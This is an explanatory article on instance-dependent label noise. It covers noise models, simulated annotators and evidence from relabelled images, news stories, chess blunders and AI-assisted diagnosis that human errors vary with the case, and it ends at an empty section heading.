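# Instance-Dependent Label Noise: Modelling Human Error Rates That Vary with the Case

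## Labels, annotators and error rates

Instance-dependent label noise is error in labelled data whose probability depends on the features of the individual case. People who sort, diagnose or judge, for example, make more mistakes on some cases than on others. Researchers in statistics and machine learning model these errors to train reliable models on partly wrong labels and to build programs that can stand in for fallible people in experiments.

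Supervised learning, the most common way of building a predictive model, depends on labels. An algorithm receives many examples, each pairing a description of a case with a label, and searches for a rule that predicts the labels of new cases. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a simple illustration in which the cases are pictures and the labels are "cat" and "dog". An annotator is whoever gives the label, usually a person and sometimes a program used in place of one.

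Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, attribute labelling errors to insufficient information, mistakes by experts, partly subjective judgements, and faults in communication or encoding. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, cite reports that between 8.0% and 38.5% of the labels in real-world datasets are wrong.

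### Notation

The symbol x stands for everything recorded about a case, such as the pixels of an image. The true label y is the one researchers treat as correct and count errors against, and ỹ is the label the annotator gave. A typical dataset contains x and ỹ but not y.

The error function gives the probability of a wrong label for a case x whose true label is y:

ρ_y(x) = P(ỹ ≠ y | x, y)

The symbol follows *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016), which studies tasks with two classes, +1 and −1. In its model, a case is drawn together with its true label, and the label is then flipped with probability ρ_y(x). Each case therefore has two error probabilities, one if it is truly positive and one if it is truly negative. The model requires the two to sum to less than 1 for every case. Without this condition, an annotator could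 mislabel 30% of positives and 70% of negatives. That annotator would answer "positive" 70% of the time in both classes, so the answer would carry no information about the truth.

The noise rate is the share of labels in a dataset that differ from the true label. Its expected value is the average of the error function over all cases.

With more than two classes, it also matters which wrong label the annotator picks. A transition matrix records this in a table, whose entry in row i and column j, written T_ij, is the probability that a case of true class i receives label j. Each row sums to 1, and the diagonal holds the probabilities of a correct label. When errors depend on the case, every case has its own matrix T(x), as in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026), and the diagonal entry for class i is 1 − ρ_i(x). Some papers, including *Estimation of the Label-Noise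 Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026), put the true class in the columns instead.

### Kinds of noise

Under **uniform noise**, every label has the same chance of being wrong, and all wrong labels are equally likely. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026), uniform noise with K classes and a noise rate δ means that the annotator gives the true label with probability 1 − δ and each of the other K − 1 labels with probability δ/(K − 1). With ten classes and a noise rate of 18%, each wrong label has a probability of 2%.

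Under **class-conditional noise** the chance of each wrong label depends on the true label only. One transition matrix T serves the whole dataset, but its rows may differ. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, give the example of annotators who mistake wolves for huskies at a roughly constant rate, whatever the background or angle of the picture. The exact condition is a statement of conditional independence:

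P(ỹ | x, y) = P(ỹ | y)

In words, once we know the true label, the features of the case carry no further information about which label the annotator gave. Error rates can still differ between groups of pictures, so a batch full of wolves will have a higher error rate than a batch full of sheep if annotators find wolves harder. But the condition rules out error rates that vary with the features within a class, and we can test it by checking for such variation among cases with the same true label.

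Under **instance-dependent noise**, the chance of each wrong label depends on the features of the case as well as its true label, so two wolves can have different chances of being mislabelled as huskies. This is the general case. For two classes, *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) describes class-conditional noise as the special case where each class's error probability is constant over x, and uniform noise as the case where those two constants are also equal. Theorists also study versions with limits on how large the error probabilities may be, notably Massart and Tsybakov noise.

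Researchers have a practical reason to prefer the class-conditional assumption, because a large dataset may well be enough to estimate the 90 free entries of a ten-class matrix, whereas a separate matrix for every case cannot be estimated without further assumptions. De Juan and co-authors describe the assumption as standard and report that it has been effective even where the noise may vary across cases. Islam and co-authors argue that it often fails in practice because difficult or ambiguous examples are mislabelled more often. These positions are compatible, since a model that is wrong about where errors fall can still be good enough for training a classifier, though it is a poor basis for predicting which cases need a second look.

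A fourth model lets the error rate depend on the annotator as well as the case. In *Transferring Annotator- and Instance-dependent Transition Matrix for Learning from Crowds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) give each annotator j a separate transition matrix for each case, T^j(x). They count at least r × n × C × C parameters, for n cases, r labels per case and C classes. For 50,000 images in ten classes with three labels each, that comes to 15 million parameters, against 150,000 labels. Most earlier work therefore dropped one of the two dependencies, usually the one on the case.

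Even this model assumes that an annotator does not change from one day to the next. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split labelling error into parts due to the case, the annotator, and the situation, such as fatigue or distraction. In their example of annotator error, someone without medical knowledge twice marks as false the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. In their example of situational error, an annotator marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is" as true on one occasion and false on the next.

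### A worked example

Zhu and co-authors use medical images as their standard example of instance-dependent noise, because annotators are more likely to mislabel a blurry X-ray than a clear one.

An annotator labels 1,000 chest X-rays, 800 clear and 200 blurred, as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The annotator mislabels 5% of the clear images and 40% of the blurred ones, whatever the true diagnosis. That makes 40 errors on clear images and 80 on blurred ones, a total of 120, so the overall noise rate is 12%.

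Suppose a researcher knows only the overall error rate of 12% and simulates the annotator with uniform noise. The simulation also produces about 120 errors, but about 96 of them fall on clear images and 24 on blurred ones.

Class-conditional noise does little better. Suppose 100 of the patients have pneumonia and 60 of their images are blurred, compared with 140 of the 900 images from patients without it. The annotator then mislabels 26 of the 100 pneumonia cases (26%) and 94 of the 900 others (about 10%). A researcher who saw only these two rates would conclude that the annotator has trouble recognising pneumonia, although blur accounts for the whole difference. A simulation with these rates still puts most of the errors on clear images, while the annotator makes most of them on blurred ones.

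| Source of the errors | Errors among 800 clear images | Errors among 200 blurred images | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The annotator | 40 | 80 | 12% |
| Uniform noise | 96 | 24 | 12% |
| Class-conditional noise | 90 | 30 | 12% |

The noise rate is right in every row and describes neither group of images.

Assuming uniform noise overstates how well majority voting repairs the labels. If three annotators of this kind label every image and err independently, a uniform error rate of 12% would leave about 40 of the 1,000 majority labels wrong, so voting would remove two thirds of the errors. With the real pattern, about 76 are wrong, 6 on clear images and 70 on blurred ones, so voting removes little more than a third. Most of the errors on blurred images remain because at least two of the three annotators mislabel a blurred image with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352.

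### Other names for the same things

Several research communities arrived at these distinctions separately, and their terms differ. Machine-learning papers use the terms symmetric and asymmetric noise. They also call instance-dependent noise "feature-dependent noise", a term that Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, associate with the earlier work. Statisticians often use a taxonomy from Frénay and Verleysen (2015), in *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, which borrows its terms from the study of missing data and calls instance-dependent noise "noisy not at random". Despite the name, the errors are still random, but their probability varies with the features.

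| Kind of noise | The error depends on | Statistical taxonomy | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | nothing | noisy completely at random (NCAR) | symmetric noise, random classification noise |
| Class-conditional | the true label | noisy at random (NAR) | asymmetric, label-dependent or class-dependent noise |
| Instance-dependent | the true label and the features | noisy not at random (NNAR) | feature-dependent noise, instance- and label-dependent noise |
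| Annotator- and instance-dependent | the true label, the features and the annotator | no separate term | labeler-dependent noise |

Two sources use these terms differently. Diochnos classifies feature-dependent noise as "noisy at random", keeps "not at random" for errors that an adversary chooses, and warns that no division into these three categories is universally accepted. Menon and co-authors use "instance-dependent" more narrowly, for errors that vary with the case but are equally likely in both classes. The X-ray annotator also fits this narrower definition.

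### Why researchers simulate annotators

The obvious way to study human error is to have many people label each case, but few such datasets exist, and most have either few cases or few labels per case. *CIFAR-10* is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. According to *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026), one relabelled version, CIFAR-10H, has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 images, while another, CIFAR-10N, has about three for each of 50,000 images. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) uses text collections that include 4,000 medical sentences with 15 annotators each, 7,000 chatbot sentences with eight, and 800 sentence pairs with ten.

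Three labels per case are too few to estimate each case's error rate. In the X-ray example, three readers would all label a blurred image correctly 22% of the time, and at least one of them would get a clear image wrong 14% of the time. Few projects can pay for 51 readers, but that many would separate the two groups easily, with about 20 wrong labels per blurred image and two or three per clear one.

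Real data also lack true labels that are known with certainty. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) states that a benchmark must therefore either assume a proxy for the true label or use simulation, and the paper does both. Its synthetic study generates 50,000 units with known true labels. Its study of about 116,000 online comments uses the verdict of a reference panel of raters as the proxy, so it can test only whether a method recovers that verdict.

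Researchers cannot freely adjust the amount of noise in a real dataset. *crowd-hpo* (2025) approximates this by keeping only one or two labels per case, chosen either at random or to be wrong where a wrong one exists. This produces versions of the same data with different amounts of noise. The method can increase the proportion of crowdworkers' mistakes in the data, but it cannot add mistakes they did not make or show how the same people would have done on harder material.

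Simulated annotators remove these limits because the experimenter knows every true label, sets the error probabilities and can generate as many labels as needed. *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators* (2025) uses artificial annotators because they make controlled experiments possible, and cites several earlier studies that did the same.

However, simulations that give the experimenter more control over the errors tend to be less realistic. Dawson and Polikar built ten artificial labelers by training ten neural networks on 200 handwritten digits each. The networks got about 7.6% of new digits wrong, and their errors depended on the digit, as a person's might. But because the errors came from the networks, Dawson and Polikar could not set the noise rate precisely, so they varied the number of deliberately hostile labelers instead. *REALM* (2026) simulates three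 annotators for multiple-choice questions, each of whom gives the true answer with a fixed probability. The experimenter controls that probability exactly, but it is the same for easy and hard questions.

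## Evidence that people err more on some cases than on others

The X-ray annotator in the worked example is fictional, but a few collections of photographs, news stories and chess positions can be used to check whether real people also err more on some cases than on others.

### Photographs relabelled by online workers

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) collected human labels for the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Each dataset has 50,000 training photographs of 32 × 32 pixels. The original labels contain very few errors, so they can serve as the true labels.

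Wei and colleagues hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and published their answers as CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. For CIFAR-10N, 747 workers labelled images in batches of ten for three cents a batch plus bonuses, and three different workers labelled each image. The researchers blocked only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern and did not use the true labels to reject bad work, so the data include ordinary carelessness.

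About 18% of the individual labels in CIFAR-10N are wrong. A majority vote among each image's three workers reduces this to 9.03%. At least one of the three was wrong on 40.21% of the images. Wei and colleagues offer a "Worst" version of the data, which uses a wrong label wherever a worker gave one.

These figures rule out uniform noise. If every image had the same chance of a wrong label and the workers erred independently, a majority vote would leave about 6% of labels wrong, and all three workers would agree on the same wrong label for three or four images out of 50,000. In fact, they did so for about 240. But class-conditional noise could also produce such agreement, because workers confuse some pairs of classes, such as trucks and automobiles, much more often than others.

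In CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each image, first choosing one of 20 broad groups, such as fish or insects, and then a class within it. Workers chose the wrong class for 40.20% of images and the wrong group for 25.60%. Some of the labels counted as wrong name something that is in the picture, such as the man in a photo of a man holding a flatfish.

To test whether the noise is class-conditional, Wei and colleagues pooled similar images with the same true label and compared the groups:

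1. They trained a neural network on the true labels and used its internal representation of each image to sort every class into five clusters of similar pictures.
2. In each cluster, they counted how often workers gave each label. This estimates one row of the transition matrix for that cluster.
3. They generated synthetic labels from a single transition matrix, equal to the average human one, and counted those in the same way.
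4. They measured the squared distance between the human and synthetic rows, and compared it with the distance between two sets of synthetic rows.

If human noise were class-conditional, the human rows would differ from the synthetic rows only as much as the synthetic rows differ from each other. They differed far more (t-test, p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶ for CIFAR-10N and 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for CIFAR-100N).

The p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the researchers repeated the measurement ten times with slightly altered images but reused the same human labels each time. The p-values also do not measure how large the differences are. The direction of the result still looks secure. Worker quality varied a great deal, with first-label error rates from 13.4% in one batch to 23.7% in another. But careless workers cannot easily explain the result, because Wei and colleagues divided the images among batches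 at random, which spread those workers across all the clusters.

Within individual classes, the test detected a difference between clusters in every CIFAR-10N class except automobiles, but in only about 50 of the 100 CIFAR-100N classes. Wei and colleagues concluded that noise in the other CIFAR-100N classes may be class-conditional. This inference is weak because each CIFAR-100N class has 500 images with one label each. A cluster contains only about 100 labels, so the test could easily miss a moderate difference.

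### What networks learn from human errors

Wei and colleagues then trained the same network with about 20 methods, once on the human labels and once on synthetic labels drawn from the same transition matrix. The two sets of labels have the same noise rate and the same confusions between classes. They differ only in which images within a class carry the wrong labels, so a gap in accuracy measures the effect of instance dependence. These are some of the results for the Worst version of CIFAR-10N:

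| Training method | Trained on human labels | Trained on synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Forward correction, which adjusts training with one estimated transition matrix | 79.8% | 86.9% |
| Co-teaching+, in which two networks select examples for each other | 83.3% | 85.9% |
| CAL, designed for instance-dependent noise | 85.4% | 85.8% |
| ELR, which discourages the network from memorising labels | 83.6% | 81.9% |

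Standard training lost nine points, and forward correction, which assumes class-conditional noise, lost seven. The Worst labels exaggerate the effect because they use a wrong label wherever one exists, which concentrates the errors on images that confused at least one annotator. But standard training also lost between 4.5 and 6 points on ordinary single labels and 4.4 points on majority votes.

ELR was an exception and did better on the human labels. The strongest methods, such as DivideMix, stayed above 92% accuracy on both kinds of label. On CIFAR-100, the gap was about one point for standard training, and several methods scored slightly higher on human labels.

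Memorisation during training helps explain the gap. Wei and colleagues counted an image as memorised when the network gave any class a probability above 95%. Networks memorised more wrong labels from people than from the synthetic process. A likely reason is that people mislabel images that look like another class, so their errors follow a visible pattern that a network can learn. Random flips have no such pattern, so a network can fit them only one image at a time.

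The methods in this comparison date from 2022 or earlier, so the accuracies do not show what is achievable now. The data are still used, for example in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026), which tests its training methods on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N as well as on uniform, class-conditional and synthetic instance-dependent noise. Researchers have also begun to measure instance dependence separately from the amount of noise. Islam and colleagues use a score that is zero for class-conditional noise. In their generated datasets, a higher noise rate did not necessarily mean stronger dependence on the image.

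### News stories and tweets

Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with text in *NoisyAG-News*. This helps check whether the pattern extends beyond images, which might be a special case because a 32-pixel photograph can be hard for anyone to make out. They used 50,000 news stories from AG-News, a standard dataset with four classes: World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. Sixty annotators without special expertise worked in three groups, and each group labelled the whole collection, so every story has three labels.

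Annotators did best on Sports. They tended to file Science/Technology stories under World or Business, which is understandable for a report on a software company's earnings. A class-conditional model could reproduce these differences between classes, so Huang and colleagues ran a cluster test like that of Wei and colleagues and found that error patterns also varied between groups of similar stories within a class. The majority-vote labels differed from synthetic labels generated with the same transition matrix (p = 4.3 × 10⁻³⁶). The human labels also differed from a standard form of synthetic instance-dependent noise (p = 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁷), so making errors depend on the input is not enough to make them resemble human errors.

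The three versions of the dataset provide simpler evidence. At least one annotator was wrong on about 38% of the stories, and all three were wrong on about 10%. If every story were equally hard and annotators erred independently, a 38% chance of at least one error would imply an error rate of about 15% per label, and all three would be wrong on about 0.3% of stories, or about 160 instead of about 5,000.

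Differences between classes could account for this gap only if annotators mislabelled roughly three quarters of the stories in one class. A network trained on synthetic labels with the same transition matrix still scored above 92%, which rules this out. The errors must therefore cluster on particular stories within classes. Some of those stories may have questionable official categories.

Huang and colleagues also trained BERT, a widely used language model, on each type of label. Its accuracy with clean labels was 93.4%.

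| Share of wrong labels | Human errors | Synthetic, same transition matrix | Synthetic, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.0% | 92.9% | 92.7% |
| 20% | 85.8% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| 38% | 77.4% | 87.9% | 91.6% |

Uniform noise did almost no harm, even at 38%. Human errors at 20% did more harm than uniform errors at 38%. Huang and colleagues also tried six noise-handling methods with another language model, RoBERTa. Most barely helped at the highest noise level, although one raised accuracy from about 77% to 84.6%.

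The order of learning also differed. With synthetic noise, the model learned the correct labels first and fitted the wrong ones later, so stopping training early is a good defence. With human noise, it fitted many of the wrong labels from the start. Several data-cleaning methods rely on wrong labels being harder to fit, and they lose much of their advantage when this is not true.

Noisy test data can also hide the harm that human label errors do to a model. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) used a small dataset of tweets with each word labelled by part of speech. They replaced expert labels with mistaken ones from crowd workers, at noise levels from 0% to 20%, and measured accuracy on both noisy and clean test data. Under uniform and class-conditional noise, accuracy on the clean test data stayed high. Under the most challenging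 types of human noise, it fell steadily, while accuracy on the noisy test data appeared to rise because the model had learned the workers' mistakes and the test labels contained the same mistakes.

### Chess positions with a known right answer

The studies of photographs and news use human judgements as the true labels, but chess allows a stricter standard. For positions with six or fewer pieces, computers have worked out the exact result of perfect play and stored it in databases called tablebases. A move is an error, or blunder, if it worsens the result the player could have secured, for example by turning a certain win into a draw.

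Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, extracted such positions from about 200 million amateur games on an internet server and about a million tournament games by the world's strongest players. Removing lost positions, in which no blunder is possible, left 24.6 million moves by amateurs and 880,000 by top players.

They measured a position's difficulty by its blunder potential β, the share of legal moves that are blunders. With 20 legal moves of which 18 throw away the win, β is 0.9. This is also the probability that a player choosing at random would blunder. The observed blunder rate rose smoothly with β, and a simple formula fitted it well. Suppose that a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. The probability of a blunder is then

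γ = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the top players, which gives these probabilities:

| Blunder potential β | Amateurs | Top players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

Anderson and colleagues compared difficulty, β, with two other possible predictors, the player's skill and the time left on the clock. They measured skill by Elo rating, which is computed from past results. An amateur rated 1800 is expected to score about 97% of the points against one rated 1200. Yet at any β, raising β by 0.2 increased the blunder rate more than lowering the player's rating from 1800 to 1200 did. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often at β = 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at β = 0.3.

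The researchers then trained a classifier to predict whether a player would blunder, using 600,000 amateur moves. Half of the moves were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Information available to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of the position | 75% |
| Blunder potential alone | 73% |
| Ratings of the two players | 55% |
| Time remaining | 53% |
| All of these | 75% |

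Once the classifier had the difficulty of the position, adding rating or time did not improve its predictions. In the top players' games, where times were unavailable, it reached 77% accuracy using difficulty alone. In an online quiz, 720 chess players saw pairs of positions and guessed in which one the player had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the classifier on the same kind of pairs.

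Skill still matters despite these figures. A factor's predictive accuracy depends on how much it varies in the data, and positions vary widely in difficulty. When Anderson and colleagues held the position fixed, using 25 positions that had each produced more than 500 blunders, ratings alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy, and time alone did so with 54%. The top players also had far lower error rates at every level of β.

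Anderson and colleagues found that stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones in a few common positions, and could not explain this as deliberate strategy. A model in which greater skill always lowers the error rate cannot reproduce such cases. The researchers also found that players were more likely to blunder on moves they spent longer on, even in the same position with the same time remaining. Players apparently think longer when they are struggling, so response time may help to predict errors in tasks where nobody can compute the difficulty.

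Blunder potential is hard to apply to other tasks. Computing it requires a complete solution of the problem, and in a labelling task with ten classes it would be the same for every case, since each has nine wrong answers.

### Errors that follow an AI's advice

A case can also become harder because of what the person sees beside it. An annotator working with an AI system sees the system's answer, so this report treats that answer as part of x. If people tend to accept the answer, their error rate will depend on whether it is right.

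Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with 192 online participants. Each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants answered alone, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and then answered again. They knew the model was right most of the time, and the researchers chose the questions so that its direct answer was right on exactly three.

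Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. On the 192 occasions when the model's direct answer was wrong, participants finished with the right answer 72 times (38%). On the other 576 occasions, they must have been right about 82% of the time for overall accuracy to reach 71%.

Questions that a model gets wrong may also be harder for people, so this difference alone does not show that the advice caused the errors. The participants' stated probabilities are better evidence. After the conversation, their odds on the model's answer typically rose to about 4.5 times the original odds when the model was right and 2.2 times when it was wrong. This suggests they were somewhat able to tell good advice from bad, but on average bad advice still moved them towards the wrong answer. In a variant of the experiment, participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which made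 them more accurate when the model was wrong but did not clearly improve their accuracy overall.

In a second study, 106 paid freelancers each judged 48 such questions, spending about 20 minutes on each to research it online. They also saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. Research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. They were right on 73% to 74% of questions, about the same as a group of ten people who had only web search, and two of those ten scored higher than all 106 freelancers. Both models date from 2023, and current ones would give wrong advice on questions like these less often. The experiments do not show whether people would be better at noticing it.

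Medical studies have tested the same effect on trained readers. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible AI estimate of cancer risk and one with a badly wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one version of each case. This design separates the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the case.

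According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system, and the suggestions were wrong on 12 of the 40 test cases. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who examined brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that were not there.

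| Task and measure | Readers | Without wrong advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cases as text: correct management | Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| | Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Mammograms: correct rating | Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| | Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Brain scans: rated unremarkable | Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| | Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

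All three studies found large effects on inexperienced readers. Results differed for experienced readers, who resisted the wrong advice in two studies but lost 37 points in the other. The samples are small. The breast study had ten residents in each group, and each percentage for the brain scans is based on only 30 readings. The breast study also used no actual images, and the two radiologists who specified the cases decided the correct answers.

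Shared advice also makes majority voting less reliable. Early-stage residents given wrong advice chose the wrong management 54.7% of the time. If three of them voted and their errors were otherwise independent, the majority would be wrong 57% of the time.

Wrong advice sometimes does less damage. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, found that correct AI feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8, or by 9.6 among students. People also do not always defer to machines more than to colleagues. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a 2026 study, examined screening in which a second reader reviews a first opinion. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from an AI as if it came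 from a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms.

### From online workers to trained experts

The features that predicted error depended on the task. In photographs and news stories, errors clustered in groups of similar cases, often those that resembled another class. In chess, the share of available moves that were wrong predicted error far better than the player's rating or remaining time. When people saw an AI's answer, whether it was correct strongly predicted their errors, especially for beginners. Features that predict human error in one setting therefore cannot be assumed to work in another.

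Error rates measured on online workers do not carry over to experts, or even to other online workers. About 18% of single labels in CIFAR-10N are wrong, compared with about 5% in CIFAR-10H, whose makers removed inattentive participants and set no time limit. Chong and colleagues found that the majority label from crowd workers differed from the experts' label for 20.46% of the tweets they studied.

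The uneven pattern of errors generalizes better. In the study by Anderson and colleagues, top chess players made far fewer blunders than amateurs, but their blunders depended just as much on the position. In the fitted formula, raising β from 0.3 to 0.9 multiplies an amateur's blunder rate by about 13 and a top player's by about 19. A simulated expert with a low, constant error rate would therefore be a poor imitation of a real one.

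The evidence from medicine is weaker. The studies of radiologists show how errors change with advice, but with nine to 27 readers they are too small to measure how a specialist's unaided error rate varies from one kind of scan to another. That would take many independent readings of each scan and a reliable diagnosis from another source, such as a biopsy.

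## Mistake, ambiguity and disagreement

Every error rate depends on a decision about which labels count as wrong. Mistakes, ambiguity and disagreement can all produce the same vote count. If 35 of 50 people label a photograph "cat" and the other 15 label it "dog", the minority may have clicked the wrong button or glanced too quickly at what is plainly a cat. The photograph may also be ambiguous, so that a careful and competent person who sees only these pixels cannot be sure. On other questions, such as whether a comment is offensive, people may understand the case perfectly well and still differ for good reasons.

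### Why the labels do not reveal the cause

Call the two classes 1 and 0, and let η(x) be the probability that the true label is 1 for a case with features x. An annotator answers 1 either by labelling a true 1 correctly or by mislabelling a true 0, so the probability of observing the label 1 is

q(x) = η(x)(1 − ρ_1(x)) + (1 − η(x))ρ_0(x)

A researcher who has only the labels can estimate q(x), but not the quantities on the right-hand side. If q(x) is 0.7, several combinations fit:

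| Explanation | η(x) | ρ_1(x) | ρ_0(x) | q(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case, 30% error | 1 | 0.3 | any value | 0.7 |
| Ambiguous case, no error | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Some ambiguity and some error | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.7 |

With one label per case, the data look the same under all of these explanations. The choice between them still matters when building a simulated annotator, which should err 30% of the time if the case is clear and never if the case is ambiguous and the labels are right.

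The features x of an ambiguous case do not settle the answer, so if every label is right, whoever supplied the labels must have known something that x leaves out, such as a laboratory result. When η(x) is 0.7, an annotator who sees only x does best by always answering 1, and is still wrong on 30% of such cases. If all annotators reason this way, their vote is unanimous even though the case is ambiguous. So neither a unanimous vote nor a split vote proves whether a case is ambiguous.

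Statistical models usually assume an answer to this question. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of how researchers model disagreement, traces one family of models to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene. These models give each item a single hidden true label and treat disagreement as noise around it. Wang, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise via a Universal Probabilistic Model*, assume that annotators mislabel only "confusing" images, such as a dog that looks like a wolf. The label of a confusing image does not depend on its true class. The model therefore excludes mistakes on easy images.

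### Three hard cases

Suppose a radiologist reads a blurred X-ray as normal and a biopsy later finds a tumour. The biopsy establishes the true label, so the reading was an error, but it does not show that the radiologist was careless, because it reveals what was in the patient rather than what was visible on the film. If careful colleagues also miss the tumour on the same film, the poor image caused the error, whereas if nearly all of them find it, the radiologist made a mistake. The label is equally wrong for training a diagnostic system in both cases, but a hospital choosing between training its radiologists further and buying a better scanner needs to know the cause.

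Islam and colleagues describe a handwritten 5 in which scattered pixel errors fill the gaps until the digit looks like an 8. The label "8" is wrong because the writer meant a 5, but it is also the best answer from the degraded image, since most images that look like it are presumably 8s. Islam and colleagues generate labels by having classifiers label degraded images, then train a model on the same labels paired sometimes with the degraded images and sometimes with the originals. The "8" is plainly a mistake when paired with the original 5, even though a careful reader would give that label to the degraded image. Whether a label looks like a mistake can therefore depend on which version of the case counts as x.

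The last example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). In one item from *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), the first sentence is "Students of human misery can savor its underlying sadness and futility." The second says that these students will be delighted by how sad it is. One annotator chose entailment, because savouring something implies delight. Two chose neutral, one of them because the students might be tormented instead. The fourth chose contradiction, reasoning that "savor" means to understand, not to enjoy.

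When the four later reviewed all the explanations, two accepted only the entailment reading and two only the neutral one. Nobody accepted the contradiction, including the person who had written it. So the annotators differed for good reasons on this pair, and one had also made a mistake.

### What CIFAR-10H can and cannot show

For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues created CIFAR-10H by asking 2,571 online workers to each sort 200 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into the ten classes "as quickly and accurately as possible". Excluding 14 people who failed checks with obvious images left 511,400 labels, between 47 and 63 for each image. The researchers chose the low-resolution CIFAR-10 images partly because people make too few errors on sharp ones to give a useful signal.

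Peterson and colleagues treat the share of people who choose a class as an estimate of the probability that the image belongs to it, which is η(x) when there are two classes. They trained eight kinds of neural network on these shares and compared them with the same networks trained on single labels. Training on the shares raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of images much less similar to CIFAR-10. It also made the networks less confident when they were wrong.

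The label distributions therefore contain information about which classes an image resembles. They also show which images people disagree about, but not why they disagree. A click on "deer" for a horse could be a hurried worker's slip or a careful worker's best guess at an unclear picture. The checks removed only people who scored below 75% on the obvious images, so someone who mislabelled two out of ten of them stayed in the data.

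Reading the shares as η(x) also assumes that people's votes match the true probabilities. If everyone gave their best guess, an image with a 70% chance of being a cat would get 100% of the votes for "cat". Even if the assumption holds, 51 labels give only a rough estimate, since a true share of 70% could easily appear as 57% or 83%.

### Disagreement as information

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. On a question such as whether a comment is toxic, a majority vote discards answers that may be just as reasonable. The model is then trained towards the majority's answer, and other answers count as errors in evaluation. Plank asks researchers to publish every annotator's labels, and cites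 a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data.

Most of the variation in labels seems to come from disagreement between annotators who are each fairly sure of their answer. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators could choose several labels for a sentence pair but chose only one in 83% of their responses. They also disagreed on pairs that had previously received unanimous labels.

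But some labels are plainly wrong. In another VariErr item, the text says that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint. One annotator took this to mean that preprints can cost as much as $5. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies disagreement due to inattention or unclear guidelines as noise, which researchers can generally resolve by finding the mistake or improving the instructions. Plank also separates attention slips from human label variation, and calls telling them apart an open challenge.

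*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines label noise as a mismatch between the label a rater reports and the rater's own true judgement, rather than a mismatch with a true label. This definition works even for matters of opinion. It also suggests testing for noise by asking people whether they stand by their own labels.

### Asking annotators to check their own labels

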